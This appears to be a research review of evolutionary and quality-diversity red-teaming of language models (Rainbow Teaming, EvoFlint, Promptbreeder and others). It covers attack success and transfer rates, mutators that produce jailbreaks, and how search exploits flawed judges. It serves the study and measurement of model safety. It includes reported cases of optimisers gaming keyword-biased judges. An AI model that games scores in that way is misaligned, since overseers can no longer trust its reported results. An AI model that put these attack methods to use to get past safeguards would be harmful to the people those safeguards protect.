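| Cell | Fitness | Chance with the printed formula | Chance with a minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, what | 1 | 99.97% | 0.003% |
| Geography, where | 0.1 | 0.01% | 21% |
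| Food, what | 0.1 | 0.01% | 21% |
| Food, where | 0 | 0.005% | 58% |

With the printed formula, the program would nearly always try to replace the question that already works.

The paper's results also suggest that the experiments used the minus sign. In a grid of 100 cells where half the prompts have a fitness of 1 and half have a fitness of 0, the printed formula would select a weak cell about once in 22,000 draws. A run of 2,000 iterations with 32 prompts per iteration makes 64,000 draws, so only about three would go to weak cells, and the archive would stay half finished. In the experiments, however, the archives ended with working attacks in more than 90% of their cells.

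The mistake is therefore probably in the printed formula, not the program. Samvelyan's thesis has the same formula next to the same comment about a bias towards low fitness. Anyone rebuilding the method from either text should follow the comment rather than the formula.

### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

The main experiments targeted four small open models for 2,000 iterations each, with three runs per model. GPT-4 judged the final archives, and its verdicts matched those of human raters about as often as the raters matched each other. About 92% of the prompts worked on Llama 2 7B chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and about 98% worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The method also reached at least 90% on the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, so the larger models were no safer.

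These percentages can't be compared directly with AutoDAN's 60.8% on Llama 2, because AutoDAN had to make the model comply with each request on a fixed list, while Rainbow Teaming only has to find some request in a broad category that the model will answer badly. The archive then keeps the best one. With 32 prompts per iteration, a full run makes about 640 attempts for each cell, but the success rate covers only the 100 prompts left at the end. It shows that nearly every combination of category and style has at least one working attack, but we can infer little from it about how often an ordinary prompt of that kind would succeed.

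Llama 2's original system prompt, which stressed safety, cut the attack success rate from 92% to 51% as scored by GPT-4, and from 95% to 74% as scored by Llama Guard. A system prompt that stressed only helpfulness reduced the GPT-4 figure to 82%. The developers had withdrawn the safety prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions. AutoDAN also did poorly against Llama 2 with a strict system prompt, but Rainbow Teaming still filled about half of its grid.

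Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) later got much lower success rates from Rainbow Teaming when they ran it for their paper *RainbowPlus* on four open models from 2024, starting from prompts in six datasets.

| Target | Rainbow Teaming success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3–14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29–32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36–47% |
| Ministral 8B | 54–64% |

The newer models may have been harder to attack, but the set-up was also weaker. Dang and colleagues used a mutator with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion and stopped after 1,000 iterations. They were also promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to tune the older one. The most successful version of their method reached 66% to 97% on the same models with the same small mutator, so the mutator's size can't be the whole explanation. The results show that the 92% figure doesn't always hold for other models and settings.

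### The comparison with PAIR

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether Rainbow Teaming could produce particular harmful behaviours chosen in advance. They replaced the ten risk categories with the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public list. Ten attack styles for each behaviour gave 1,000 prompts. They compared the results with PAIR, a 2023 method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to obtain one stated behaviour. Their version of PAIR used the same mutator as Rainbow Teaming and produced 2,000 prompts. The target answered each prompt four times, and one harmful answer counted as a success.

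| Measure | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts, JailbreakBench's classifier | 1 | 8 |
| Behaviours obtained, JailbreakBench's classifier | 1 | 7 |
| Successful prompts, Llama Guard | 14 | 66 |
| Behaviours obtained, Llama Guard | 11 | 41 |
| Similarity among prompts (lower means more varied) | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming outperformed PAIR on every measure, but the size of its lead depends on the judge and on the version of PAIR. According to JailbreakBench's classifier, Rainbow Teaming elicited 7 of the 100 behaviours. An earlier version of PAIR with a different attacking model had elicited 4, a fairly small gap. The comparison also counts finished prompts, not the computation used to produce them, and Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that Rainbow Teaming needs far more computation than simpler methods such as PAIR.

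The drop in success is more informative than the lead. Even by Llama Guard's count, only 66 of the 1,000 prompts (6.6%) worked, compared with more than 90% in the main experiments. When a grid category is just "fraud", the mutator can drift towards whatever kind of fraud the target handles badly. A fixed list of behaviours prevents this. The breadth of the categories therefore probably explains much of the high success rates in the main experiments.

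### Transfer between models

Samvelyan and colleagues measured transfer by taking the prompts from three finished archives for each of the four models and trying them on the other three models and on GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI. Each prompt again got four attempts, and Llama Guard judged the replies. The table's rows list the models on which the prompts evolved, and its columns list the models on which they were tried.

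| Evolved on | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

Prompts tried on a model they hadn't evolved on succeed 46% of the time on average, about half their rate on the original model, but the rates range from 1% to 93%. Prompts that evolved on the safer Llama models usually worked on Mistral and Vicuna, while prompts from Mistral and Vicuna almost never worked on Llama 2. AutoDAN's prompts followed the same pattern.

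A likely explanation is that crude attacks succeed against a weakly defended model, so selection does little to favour better ones. On a safer model, the search keeps only stronger prompts, and these also work on models with fewer defences.

Prompts evolved against Vicuna succeeded 93% of the time on Mistral but 3% of the time on Llama 2 chat, even though Vicuna and Llama 2 chat both derive from Llama 2. Their different safety training seems to have mattered more than their common origin.

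How well prompts work on a closed model depends on which model they were evolved on. Prompts evolved on Llama 3 worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time, compared with only 12% for prompts evolved on Mistral. Rainbow Teaming needs only the target's replies, so a team with enough access could also evolve prompts directly on the closed model.

### What a run costs

One iteration takes two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, so a run of 2,000 iterations needs 14,000 calls. Each call handles a batch of prompts, and the paper gives the usual batch size as 16 in one place and 32 in another. A run could therefore involve roughly 220,000 to 450,000 model responses to produce an archive of 100 prompts.

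A run usually took about two days. The team had access to a cluster of 128 to 256 A100s, which were powerful data-centre processors at the time. More than half of the calls go to the judge, so the team suggests that a model able to judge reliably in a single call would reduce the computation considerably. They also point out that users can collect extra prompts from earlier stages of a run, since better prompts replace older ones in the archive.

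Smaller models make the method much faster. In tests by Dang and colleagues, 1,000 iterations took between 1.2 and 14.8 hours, depending on the target. These runs also had much lower success rates, so the smaller models may have reduced quality as well as running time.

### The limits of a fixed grid

Samvelyan and colleagues list three limitations besides the cost, and two of them come from the grid. The designers must choose the categories before the search starts, and the search can't add new ones. An attack that depends on something outside these categories, such as a conversation that becomes harmful only after several turns, has no cell. The search may still find a prompt with an unexpected trick and file it under an existing label, but the archive won't show that it is a new kind of attack.

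Later work has the same problem. Dang and colleagues also choose their categories by hand and name this as a weakness. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to models that score steps of reasoning. Its grid combines five ways of editing the reasoning with five sizes of edit, and the paper warns that these cells sort the chosen family of attacks but don't cover every possible edit. *T-MAP* (2026) uses a grid of risks and styles to test AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools. It reports wide coverage of the grid, but because coverage alone doesn't prove variety, it also measures how much the attacks differ in their actions, wording and meaning.

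Shelar and Desell group prompts into species by the similarity of their text instead of using a grid, so nobody has to name the groups beforehand. The groups depend on how the program measures similarity, however, and two prompts with different wording may exploit the same weakness.

The grid also limits how many attacks a run can return, to 100 for a ten-by-ten grid with one prompt per cell. Adding a third feature with ten values would raise the limit to 1,000, but the same number of iterations would then give each cell only a tenth as many attempts. Dang and colleagues instead let each cell hold every prompt whose fitness exceeds a threshold. They argue that keeping only one prompt throws away useful parents. Their runs returned an average of about 6,400 to 10,400 prompts, depending on the target. However, they measured variety only for a version with one prompt per cell, so their figures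 don't show how many of the thousands of prompts are really different. In that version, variety was about the same as Rainbow Teaming's on three of the four models and slightly lower on the fourth.

The last limitation is that Rainbow Teaming's search is undirected and open-ended, so it is poor at producing one particular behaviour, such as a fake news article about a specific public figure. The JailbreakBench results show how far its success can fall when the request is specific. Samvelyan and colleagues regard this as a partial safeguard, because a costly, undirected method is less attractive to someone with a specific harmful purpose. They also chose not to publish the mutator's instructions.

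## What varies and what is inherited

AutoDAN and Rainbow Teaming both have parents, offspring and mutations, at least in name. A population of prompts can also meet biologists' criteria for evolution by natural selection. These prompts differ from living things mainly in what selects them and where new variation comes from, and both differences affect which attacks a search can find.

### Lewontin's three conditions

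Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. First, individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour. Second, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates. Third, fitness is heritable, so parents that leave many descendants tend to have offspring that do the same. The population will evolve as long as all three hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea.

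The principles don't depend on genes. Lewontin points out that cultural inheritance would work just as well, and that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

Prompts vary easily, but only some of the differences between them affect selection. Selection acts on the target model's reply, so two wordings that draw the same reply are equivalent for the search.

AutoDAN and Rainbow Teaming meet the second condition in different ways. AutoDAN gives fitter prompts more offspring. Rainbow Teaming picks parents from its archive with equal probability, so a successful prompt has more offspring only if it stays in the archive longer. In a full grid of 100 cells, a prompt that survives for 500 draws becomes a parent about five times, while one that is replaced after 20 draws will probably never be picked.

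The third condition is harder to meet. A program could write every prompt from scratch and keep the best, which would give it variation and selection but no inheritance. Animal and plant breeders use a simple equation for the effect of inheritance:

R = h² × S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the heritability, between 0 and 1. Suppose a set of trivia questions fools a model 20% of the time on average, and the questions chosen as parents fool it 60% of the time. S is then 40 points. If rewriting preserves three quarters of that advantage, the offspring fool the model 50% of the time. If it preserves none, they are back at 20%, however strict the selection was. (The equation assumes that rewriting doesn't help or harm the questions on average.)

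A high success rate at the end of a run doesn't prove that anything evolved, because writing thousands of unrelated prompts and keeping the best ones also produces a high success rate.

### Why prompt search is closer to breeding

Lewontin's second principle covers any cause of unequal reproduction, including droughts and dog breeders' preferences. Prompt search resembles dog breeding because its designers decide how to measure fitness, how many prompts the population holds and which of them may become parents. A prompt has descendants because it did well on the chosen measure, whereas fitness in nature depends on how well organisms survive and reproduce, with no standard set in advance.

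A prompt also can't copy itself without help, but neither can genes or viruses. Godfrey-Smith calls them "scaffolded reproducers", which the essay *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* explains are things that reproduce only by using machinery that isn't their own. A prompt that depends on a language model to rewrite it fits that description fairly well.

In one of Lewontin's examples, researchers put RNA molecules in a test tube with the enzyme and building blocks needed to copy them. Copying mistakes produced variants, some of which spread. When the researchers added a chemical that slowed copying, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The researchers controlled the conditions but didn't choose which molecules to copy; the resistant variant took over because it copied faster. A prompt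 search instead works like a breeder, scoring each candidate and then selecting which to copy.

Designers of a prompt search can also choose what produces variation, whereas traditional breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear.

### Language models as mutators

Researchers who evolve computer programs had long struggled to produce useful variation. According to the review *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023), changing code one character at a time gives an enormous number of possible edits, and even a small edit can completely change what a program does. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues had a language model make the edits instead.

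The same problem arises in English. Deleting two letters from "What is the capital of Australia?" can turn it into a question about Austria, but most other deletions produce a misspelling. A language model can rewrite the question as "Which city is Australia's seat of government?", which asks the same thing but shares few words with the original.

Lehman and colleagues used a model trained on changes programmers made to code on GitHub, each paired with a short message describing it. Given a program and a message, the model predicts a change that a person might make, so the message serves as a mutation instruction.

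They tested the idea on a short program that reports whether the number of ones among four binary digits is odd. They added up to five bugs, and each mutation method had to fix them all in a single step. Random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed as the number of bugs grew, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts. If a random edit had a 1 in 20 chance of fixing any one bug, it would fix all five only once in 20⁵ attempts, or 3.2 million. The language model could fix all five because it can make several related changes at once. Four of the bugs were misnamed variables, and the model's success rate fell mainly when the fifth bug, a different type, was added.

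In their main experiment, the team combined this kind of mutation with MAP-Elites to evolve Python programs that design simulated walking robots. The search started from one mediocre hand-written program and produced hundreds of thousands of working ones.

Red-teaming systems apply the same reasoning to prompts. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes its mutation method as one that preserves a prompt's core intent while exploring new variants. This is a design aim rather than a measured result, and preserving the meaning may not be enough. If a trivia question fools a model because of its clumsy wording, a mutator that tidies the wording removes the effect even though it keeps the meaning. For fitness to be heritable, the offspring must keep whatever made the parent work, but often the designers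 don't know what that was and the mutator can't identify it.

### What the mutator leaves out

A language model's rewrites also tend toward certain kinds of changes. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied this tendency by removing selection. They gave a language model a small program that steered an agent around a grid and asked for a mutated version, then repeated the request on each new version for 300 steps. At each step they recorded the exact program and its structure, meaning the program with details such as left and right blanked out.

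Half of the chains visited no more than about 10 different structures. Ordinary random mutation, starting from the same programs, visited about 143. In 87% of the 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps, so more than 93% of the mutations in those chains returned to a structure that had already appeared. One chain spent most of its steps alternating between two programs.

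The number of structures depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. In repeated runs, an instruction that asked for exploratory changes led to 140 structures on average, while one that asked for a small mutation led to 1.7. Instructions that looked similar could give very different results. The number also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one structure in a chain, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 225, although the team ran only one chain for each pairing of model and instruction.

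These experiments used a very small programming language, so the figures may not carry over to English. Several prompt searches rely on paraphrasing, though, and Gurkan and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing of a text often ended up alternating between two versions. They leave open whether selection can push a model out of its habits. If it doesn't, some attacks may never appear however long the search runs, which is another reason an archive cell can stay empty.

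A safety-trained mutator may also refuse to write an attack. *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using a version of Google's open model Gemma 3 modified to suppress refusals. Otherwise, an attempt could end because the attacking model refused to continue, which would provide no information about the target.

### From sentences to strategies

Offspring inherit sentences and words in AutoDAN and descend from whole prompts in Rainbow Teaming. Both systems store exactly the text that the target will read. Some later systems store a description of an attack and write prompts from it when needed, so the idea behind the attack can survive while its wording changes completely. The relation between description and prompt resembles that between genes and the body that develops from them.

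*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) applied this approach to models that accept both images and text. It starts with one example and builds a collection of written strategies. A language model revises promising strategies based on how they failed. Each revision replaces the old version before being tested, so the process is closer to redrafting than to selection.

When a strategy is separate from its test cases, a test case may succeed without following the strategy, and the program may then wrongly credit the strategy. TreeTeaming therefore uses another model to check each test case against the strategy's description. In *RedDarwin* (2026), the inherited unit is larger still, an executable attack procedure that includes its own search steps.

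EvoFlint evolves plans for conversations of up to ten turns. Each plan consists of phases, each with an aim and a turn limit. For example, a harmless plan to get a model to name the wrong capital might have two turns of chat about holidays in Australia, three about Sydney's landmarks and one that asks for the capital. The attacking model improvises the wording, so one plan can produce many different conversations.

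The program makes new plans in four ways:

| Method | Share of new plans |
|---|---|
| The mutator reads the parent's transcripts and scores, works out what went wrong and revises the plan | 35% |
| The mutator varies the parent freely, without seeing the results | 35% |
| The mutator combines phases from two parents | 20% |
| The mutator invents a plan with no parent | 10% |

The first method is quite unlike mutation in nature, which doesn't respond to an organism's reasons for failing. EvoFlint also has a shared memory. After each generation, a language model reads the conversations and records up to three observations about the target, which the program can use when making later plans. A plan can therefore benefit from what was learned from an unrelated plan.

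This makes inheritance harder to trace. Godfrey-Smith (2009) points out in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that we can speak of heritability and fitness only if we know which organism is the parent of which. EvoFlint records each plan's ancestry, but a plan may succeed because of the shared memory rather than because of its parents.

Each plan gets three trial conversations. Its fitness combines the share of trials that ended in a violation with the severity of the worst reply at any turn. Including severity lets a near miss outrank a plan that the target refused every time. Three trials give only a rough estimate of the violation rate, since a plan that works 30% of the time has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing all three. The archive holds up to 15 plans in each of six risk categories and favours plans that differ from their neighbours. A run of five generations, with 15 candidates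 per category in each generation, tests 450 plans in 1,350 conversations.

### What EvoFlint found

Qiao and colleagues tested EvoFlint on 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public test set, with GPT-4o as the judge. The strongest competing system was X-Teaming, which writes new conversation plans for each behaviour. The table shows the share of behaviours that each system elicited.

| Target | X-Teaming | EvoFlint | Difference in points |
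|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 98.7% | 36.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.4% | 59.7% | 42.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.1% | 94.3% | 18.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.2% | 35.8% | 15.6 |
| Average | 44.0% | 72.1% | 28.1 |

The paper's results show an average lead of more than 28 points across targets, although the paper claims that lead on every target. The X-Teaming run on Claude covered only 94 of the 159 behaviours.

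Success rates vary widely between categories of behaviour. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, EvoFlint obtained 91% of the behaviours involving computer intrusion and none of those involving chemical or biological harm. A safety team would probably find that contrast more useful than the overall figure of 35.8%.

Qiao and colleagues attribute EvoFlint's lead to reusing and recombining plans, but they don't report a run with evolution switched off. The lead may also come from having more attempts. To measure success by category, they applied all the plans stored for a category to its behaviours, and the GPT-4o archive held between 4 and 10 plans per category. If eight plans each worked 20% of the time, independently of one another, at least one would work in 83% of cases (1 − 0.8⁸). The rival systems ran with their default settings, so the comparison doesn't equalise the number of attempts. The results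 show that EvoFlint is a strong attacker, but not how much of its strength comes from inheritance.

### Attackers that learn instead of reproducing

A search can also store what it has learned in a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to adjust the weights of several attackers, each of which began as a copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The program gave each attacker its own set of attack styles to practise. It periodically reassigned the styles, favouring attackers that already produced a given style often.

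Each training step asks for a risk category c and a style s. The attacker writes a prompt x, the target gives a reply y, and judges estimate three probabilities. The reward is their product, averaged over the target's possible replies:

reward = P(category is c) × P(style is s) × P(reply is unsafe)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the reward is their product, 0.36. A prompt in a more recognisable style, with a middle value of 1, would get 0.72. Rainbow Teaming did not check whether a prompt was in the requested style, but here a judge checks every one.

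The prompts go into a grid like the one in MAP-Elites, except that each cell holds many prompts. When a cell is full, a new prompt has to beat the weakest one to get in. About half of the training steps use a new prompt, and the rest use a stored one.

Wang and colleagues' method, which they describe in terms of parent selection, variation and survival, is evolutionary only in its archive, because selection takes place only among the stored prompts. These influence later prompts when attackers train on them. The program never copies a successful attacker or removes a weak one. The attackers don't reproduce, so Lewontin's conditions don't apply to them.

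The main comparison was with GFlowNets, an earlier way of training a single attacker to produce varied prompts. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt, successful or not. The QD-Score adds up the judge's "unsafe" scores across the archive, so it rises with the number of filled cells and the quality of the attacks in them.

| Target | GFlowNets: QD-Score | GFlowNets: coverage | New method: QD-Score | New method: coverage |
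|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 81% | 101.3 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.4 | 75% | 95.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.3 | 79% | 129.6 | 97% |

The paper reports improvements of 22.13% in QD-Score and 19.33% in coverage, but both figures are average differences in points. The relative increase in average QD-Score was about 26%.

Part of the variety came from asking the attacker for it. Before any reinforcement learning, training the attacker on examples labelled with their category and style raised coverage from 60–73% to 75–83%.

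Unlike a fixed archive, a trained attacker can write new prompts without another search. But people can read an EvoFlint plan and see what it is meant to do, while they can learn very little from an attacker's weights.

### Mutation instructions that evolve

Most prompt searches use mutation instructions that people wrote before the run. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves these instructions along with the prompts. It searches for prompts that help a model answer questions correctly, mostly in arithmetic, and is not a red-teaming system.

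Each member of its population contains one or more task-prompts, P, and a mutation-prompt, M, which tells the language model how to rewrite them. A third instruction, H, tells the model how to rewrite M. The two basic steps are

P′ = LLM(M + P)

M′ = LLM(H + M)

where the plus sign joins two texts and the prime marks the new version. The second step makes the system self-referential, because the search changes its own way of producing variation.

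The program picks two members of a population of 50, scores each on 100 questions, and replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. If one member answers 62 questions correctly and the other 55, the second is replaced, even if its mutation-prompt was the better of the two. Selection acts on mutation-prompts only indirectly, since they survive by belonging to members with good task-prompts, which is another case of hitchhiking.

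Promptbreeder has nine mutation methods. One gives the model a correct worked answer and has it generate an instruction that might have led to it. Fernando and colleagues call this Lamarckian, after the theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

On a set of school maths problems, using a Google model from 2023, Promptbreeder scored 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for OPRO, a rival method with a single fixed mutation-prompt. Removing any of the self-referential parts made results worse in nearly all tests, but the greatest benefit came from rewording the task description at the start rather than from evolving the mutation-prompts. H and the overall procedure stay fixed, which Fernando and colleagues name as a limitation.

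At least one red-teaming system, *PI-Hunter* (2026), uses the idea. It looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. One step rewrites the system's mutation instructions and is called "First-Order Hyper-Mutation", a name taken from Promptbreeder.

Gurkan and colleagues' results give a good reason to try this, since the wording of a mutation instruction can greatly affect variety and people can't easily predict how. But Promptbreeder keeps mutation-prompts that come with high scores, whether or not they produce varied offspring. In a red-teaming search, this rule could favour an instruction that keeps producing the same reliable attack.

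## How success is scored, and how search exploits the scorer

Every search keeps the candidates that score well. A run can produce hundreds of thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so an automatic score has to replace human judgement of whether the target did something harmful. Every such score is sometimes wrong, and selection favours prompts whose scores are too high.

### Five kinds of fitness score

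AutoDAN's score, the likelihood of an agreeing opening, registers progress well before the target gives in but ignores the rest of the reply.

A keyword check looks only for stock refusal phrases, so it takes almost no compute and anyone can repeat it exactly. However, it only detects refusals in familiar wording, so nonsense, jokes and off-topic replies all count as successes. Wan and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for fake news, wrote a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. A keyword check counts this as a successful attack. The check also returns only yes or no, so the search gets no guidance until a prompt works.

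A safety classifier such as Llama Guard gives the probability that a reply is unsafe. It scores the whole reply, but it may miss harms outside its categories, and it gives little guidance against a well-defended target. *Auto-RT* (2025), which describes a system that rewards an attacking model for success, reports that nearly all replies from such a target count as safe and the attacker drifts towards its secondary goals. The system therefore also scores each prompt on a weakened model that fails more easily.

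Moderation services, which websites use to screen text, rate a reply on a fixed list of categories such as hate or violence. ToxSearch uses ratings from one such service as its fitness score. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the highest rating from OpenAI's service and counted anything above 0.5 as a success. That service has no category for misinformation. It also rates the reply without the request, and in tests by Wan and colleagues it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

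A pairwise comparison by a language model, as in Rainbow Teaming, ranks two replies but doesn't measure how harmful either is. If both are refusals, the one ranked more harmful is still a refusal. A comparison can therefore guide a search, but the final success rate has to be measured another way. Rainbow Teaming's judge also isn't given the prompts, so it can't assess whether a reply answers the request.

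Wan and colleagues measured how often some of these scores are wrong. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 replies from two Llama models under attack by GCG and found 48 real successes. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Real successes missed | False successes added | Share of its successes that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 7 | 27 | 60% |
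| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 35 | 45 | 22% |

The share in the last column is called precision. HarmBench's classifier has the highest precision of the four, but it achieves this by missing nearly half of the real successes.

### Why selection magnifies a judge's errors

Suppose a judge wrongly counts 5% of harmless replies as successes. (The moderation service's rate in the table is about 4.5%, or 45 of 992.) On a single prompt, that seems tolerable. But suppose a search makes 20 independent attempts at one cell of an archive, and the target answers all of them harmlessly. The chance of at least one false success is

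1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

In a grid of 100 such cells, about 64 would show a working attack even though the model had never failed. The search stores the reply that the judge got wrong and discards the ones it got right, so the archive's error rate is far higher than the judge's.

Longer searches make false successes more likely. A full Rainbow Teaming run makes about 640 attempts per cell, and over that many attempts even the 0.6% error rate of HarmBench's classifier would give a 98% chance of at least one false success. This calculation applies to searches that admit prompts on a yes-or-no verdict, but not to Rainbow Teaming itself, which admits them by comparison. Searches that use a numerical score run a similar risk. For instance, *RedTWIZ* (2025) adapts the archive to multi-turn conversations and replaces a stored set of prompts when a new set gets a higher score from a scoring model.

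The attempts in an evolutionary search aren't really independent, because a false success becomes a parent and its offspring may inherit whatever misled the judge. A calculation that treats attempts as independent can overstate the risk of false successes if the judge's errors cluster in a kind of reply that the target never gives.

False successes also make up a larger share of recorded successes when the target is safer. Suppose the judge catches every real failure but still wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses. If half of all prompts cause a real failure, about 5% of recorded successes are false, but if 1% do, 83% are false. A judge that worked well enough on 2023 models may therefore be nearly useless on a model that rarely fails.

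Reward hacking means exploiting a flawed score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of AI systems that surprised their developers, including some that satisfied the letter of a task without doing what the designers wanted. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case from prompt optimisation outside red-teaming, in which the judge heavily weighted certain keywords when it rated an AI system's explanations. The optimiser rewrote the system's prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of those keywords, which raised the scores without adding anything of substance.

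Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* that a wrong verdict doesn't prove the search has exploited the scorer. They trained an attacker to test the safeguards on a bank's language models and found that the judge sometimes credited the wrong failure. In their invented example, the attacker's goal is to obtain a recipe for chocolate cake. The reply contains someone's email address and phone number but no recipe, and the judge records a success. The attacker may have learned to cause such errors or may have been lucky. Better evidence of exploitation would be a score that rises during the search while an independent measure doesn't.

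### Rainbow Teaming's test of two judges

Samvelyan and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared two versions of Rainbow Teaming on Llama 2 7B chat. The standard version used pairwise comparison, while the other replaced a stored prompt whenever Llama Guard gave the reply to a new prompt a higher probability of being unsafe.

The version that selected on Llama Guard's score had a higher success rate than the standard version when measured with Llama Guard, but a lower one when measured with GPT-4. The researchers also thought its prompts were of poorer quality. Its archive soon stopped changing, because Llama Guard's score cannot exceed 1 and a new prompt can't beat an elite that already scores 1. The standard version kept replacing prompts even after it had filled the archive with successful ones.

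Pairwise comparison resisted the problem partly because it has no such ceiling. Samvelyan and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which language models agreed with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one.

But the standard version used comparisons instead of scores and also used a different judge model, Llama 2 70B, so part of its advantage on GPT-4's measure may come from the change of model. A version that used Llama 2 70B to give scores would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

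Comparing replies doesn't remove the problem. If the judge prefers a harmless reply to a harmful one 5% of the time, a cell that holds a real success and faces 20 harmless challengers has a 64% chance of losing it, the same as before. A real success can replace the harmless entry later, so random mistakes need not last. Rainbow Teaming also reduces these mistakes by taking the majority of several verdicts.

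Neither safeguard helps much against a consistent bias. If the judge overrates lurid language, the most lurid reply will keep winning. Language models used as judges do have strong biases of this kind. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that adding an apology to the start of a reply could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. Llama Guard's errors still affect the standard version of Rainbow Teaming, because its score decides which cells need more attempts. A cell with a falsely high score gets fewer attempts, even though it has no working attack.

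### What human raters found

Samvelyan and colleagues checked their automatic measures on 100 replies from archives evolved against Llama 2. Four of these researchers rated each reply as safe or unsafe without knowing the automatic verdicts.

| Rater | Replies rated unsafe | Agreement with a human rater |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66% | 81% |
| Llama Guard | 77% | 78% |
| Humans (average) | 70% | 83% |

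GPT-4's rate is only four points below the human average, but it disagreed with a typical rater on 19 replies. Those figures imply that it missed 11 or 12 replies the rater called unsafe and flagged seven or eight the rater called safe. By the same arithmetic, about 15 of the 77 successes Llama Guard counted were false.

Some of the agreement would also occur by chance. If two people each call 70% of replies unsafe at random, they will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

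κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The human raters' 83% agreement with each other corresponds to a κ of about 0.60, which is only moderate. GPT-4's agreement with the human raters had a κ of 0.56, and Llama Guard's had a κ of 0.44.

The gap was wider in cybersecurity. Samvelyan and colleagues evolved prompts that asked for insecure code or help with cyberattacks, and judged them with a method called CyberSecEval.

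| Target | Automatic success rate | Expert success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 100% | 94% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 100% | 92% |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 100% | 80% |

Here the search selected prompts with the same kind of judge that measured the final result, so a perfect score was unsurprising. The experts rejected between 6% and 20% of the successes. The rejection rates were highest for Llama 2 70B and CodeLlama 34B, the two models that also served as judges. These models may misjudge their own output more often, but they were also the two largest targets, and the experts checked only one run.

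### How far the result depends on the judge

The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. In the data from Wan and colleagues, GCG's success rate by human labels was 4.2% on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, too close to separate the models. HarmBench's classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 2 look weaker, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation service gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 3 look weaker, mainly because the service flagged so many of Llama 3's refusals.

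The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. When GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how such reversals arise. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

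The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as successes. A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still compare them badly. In one of their examples, two models each give harmful replies to half of all prompts, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. But it measures a success rate of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model's replies, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second's.

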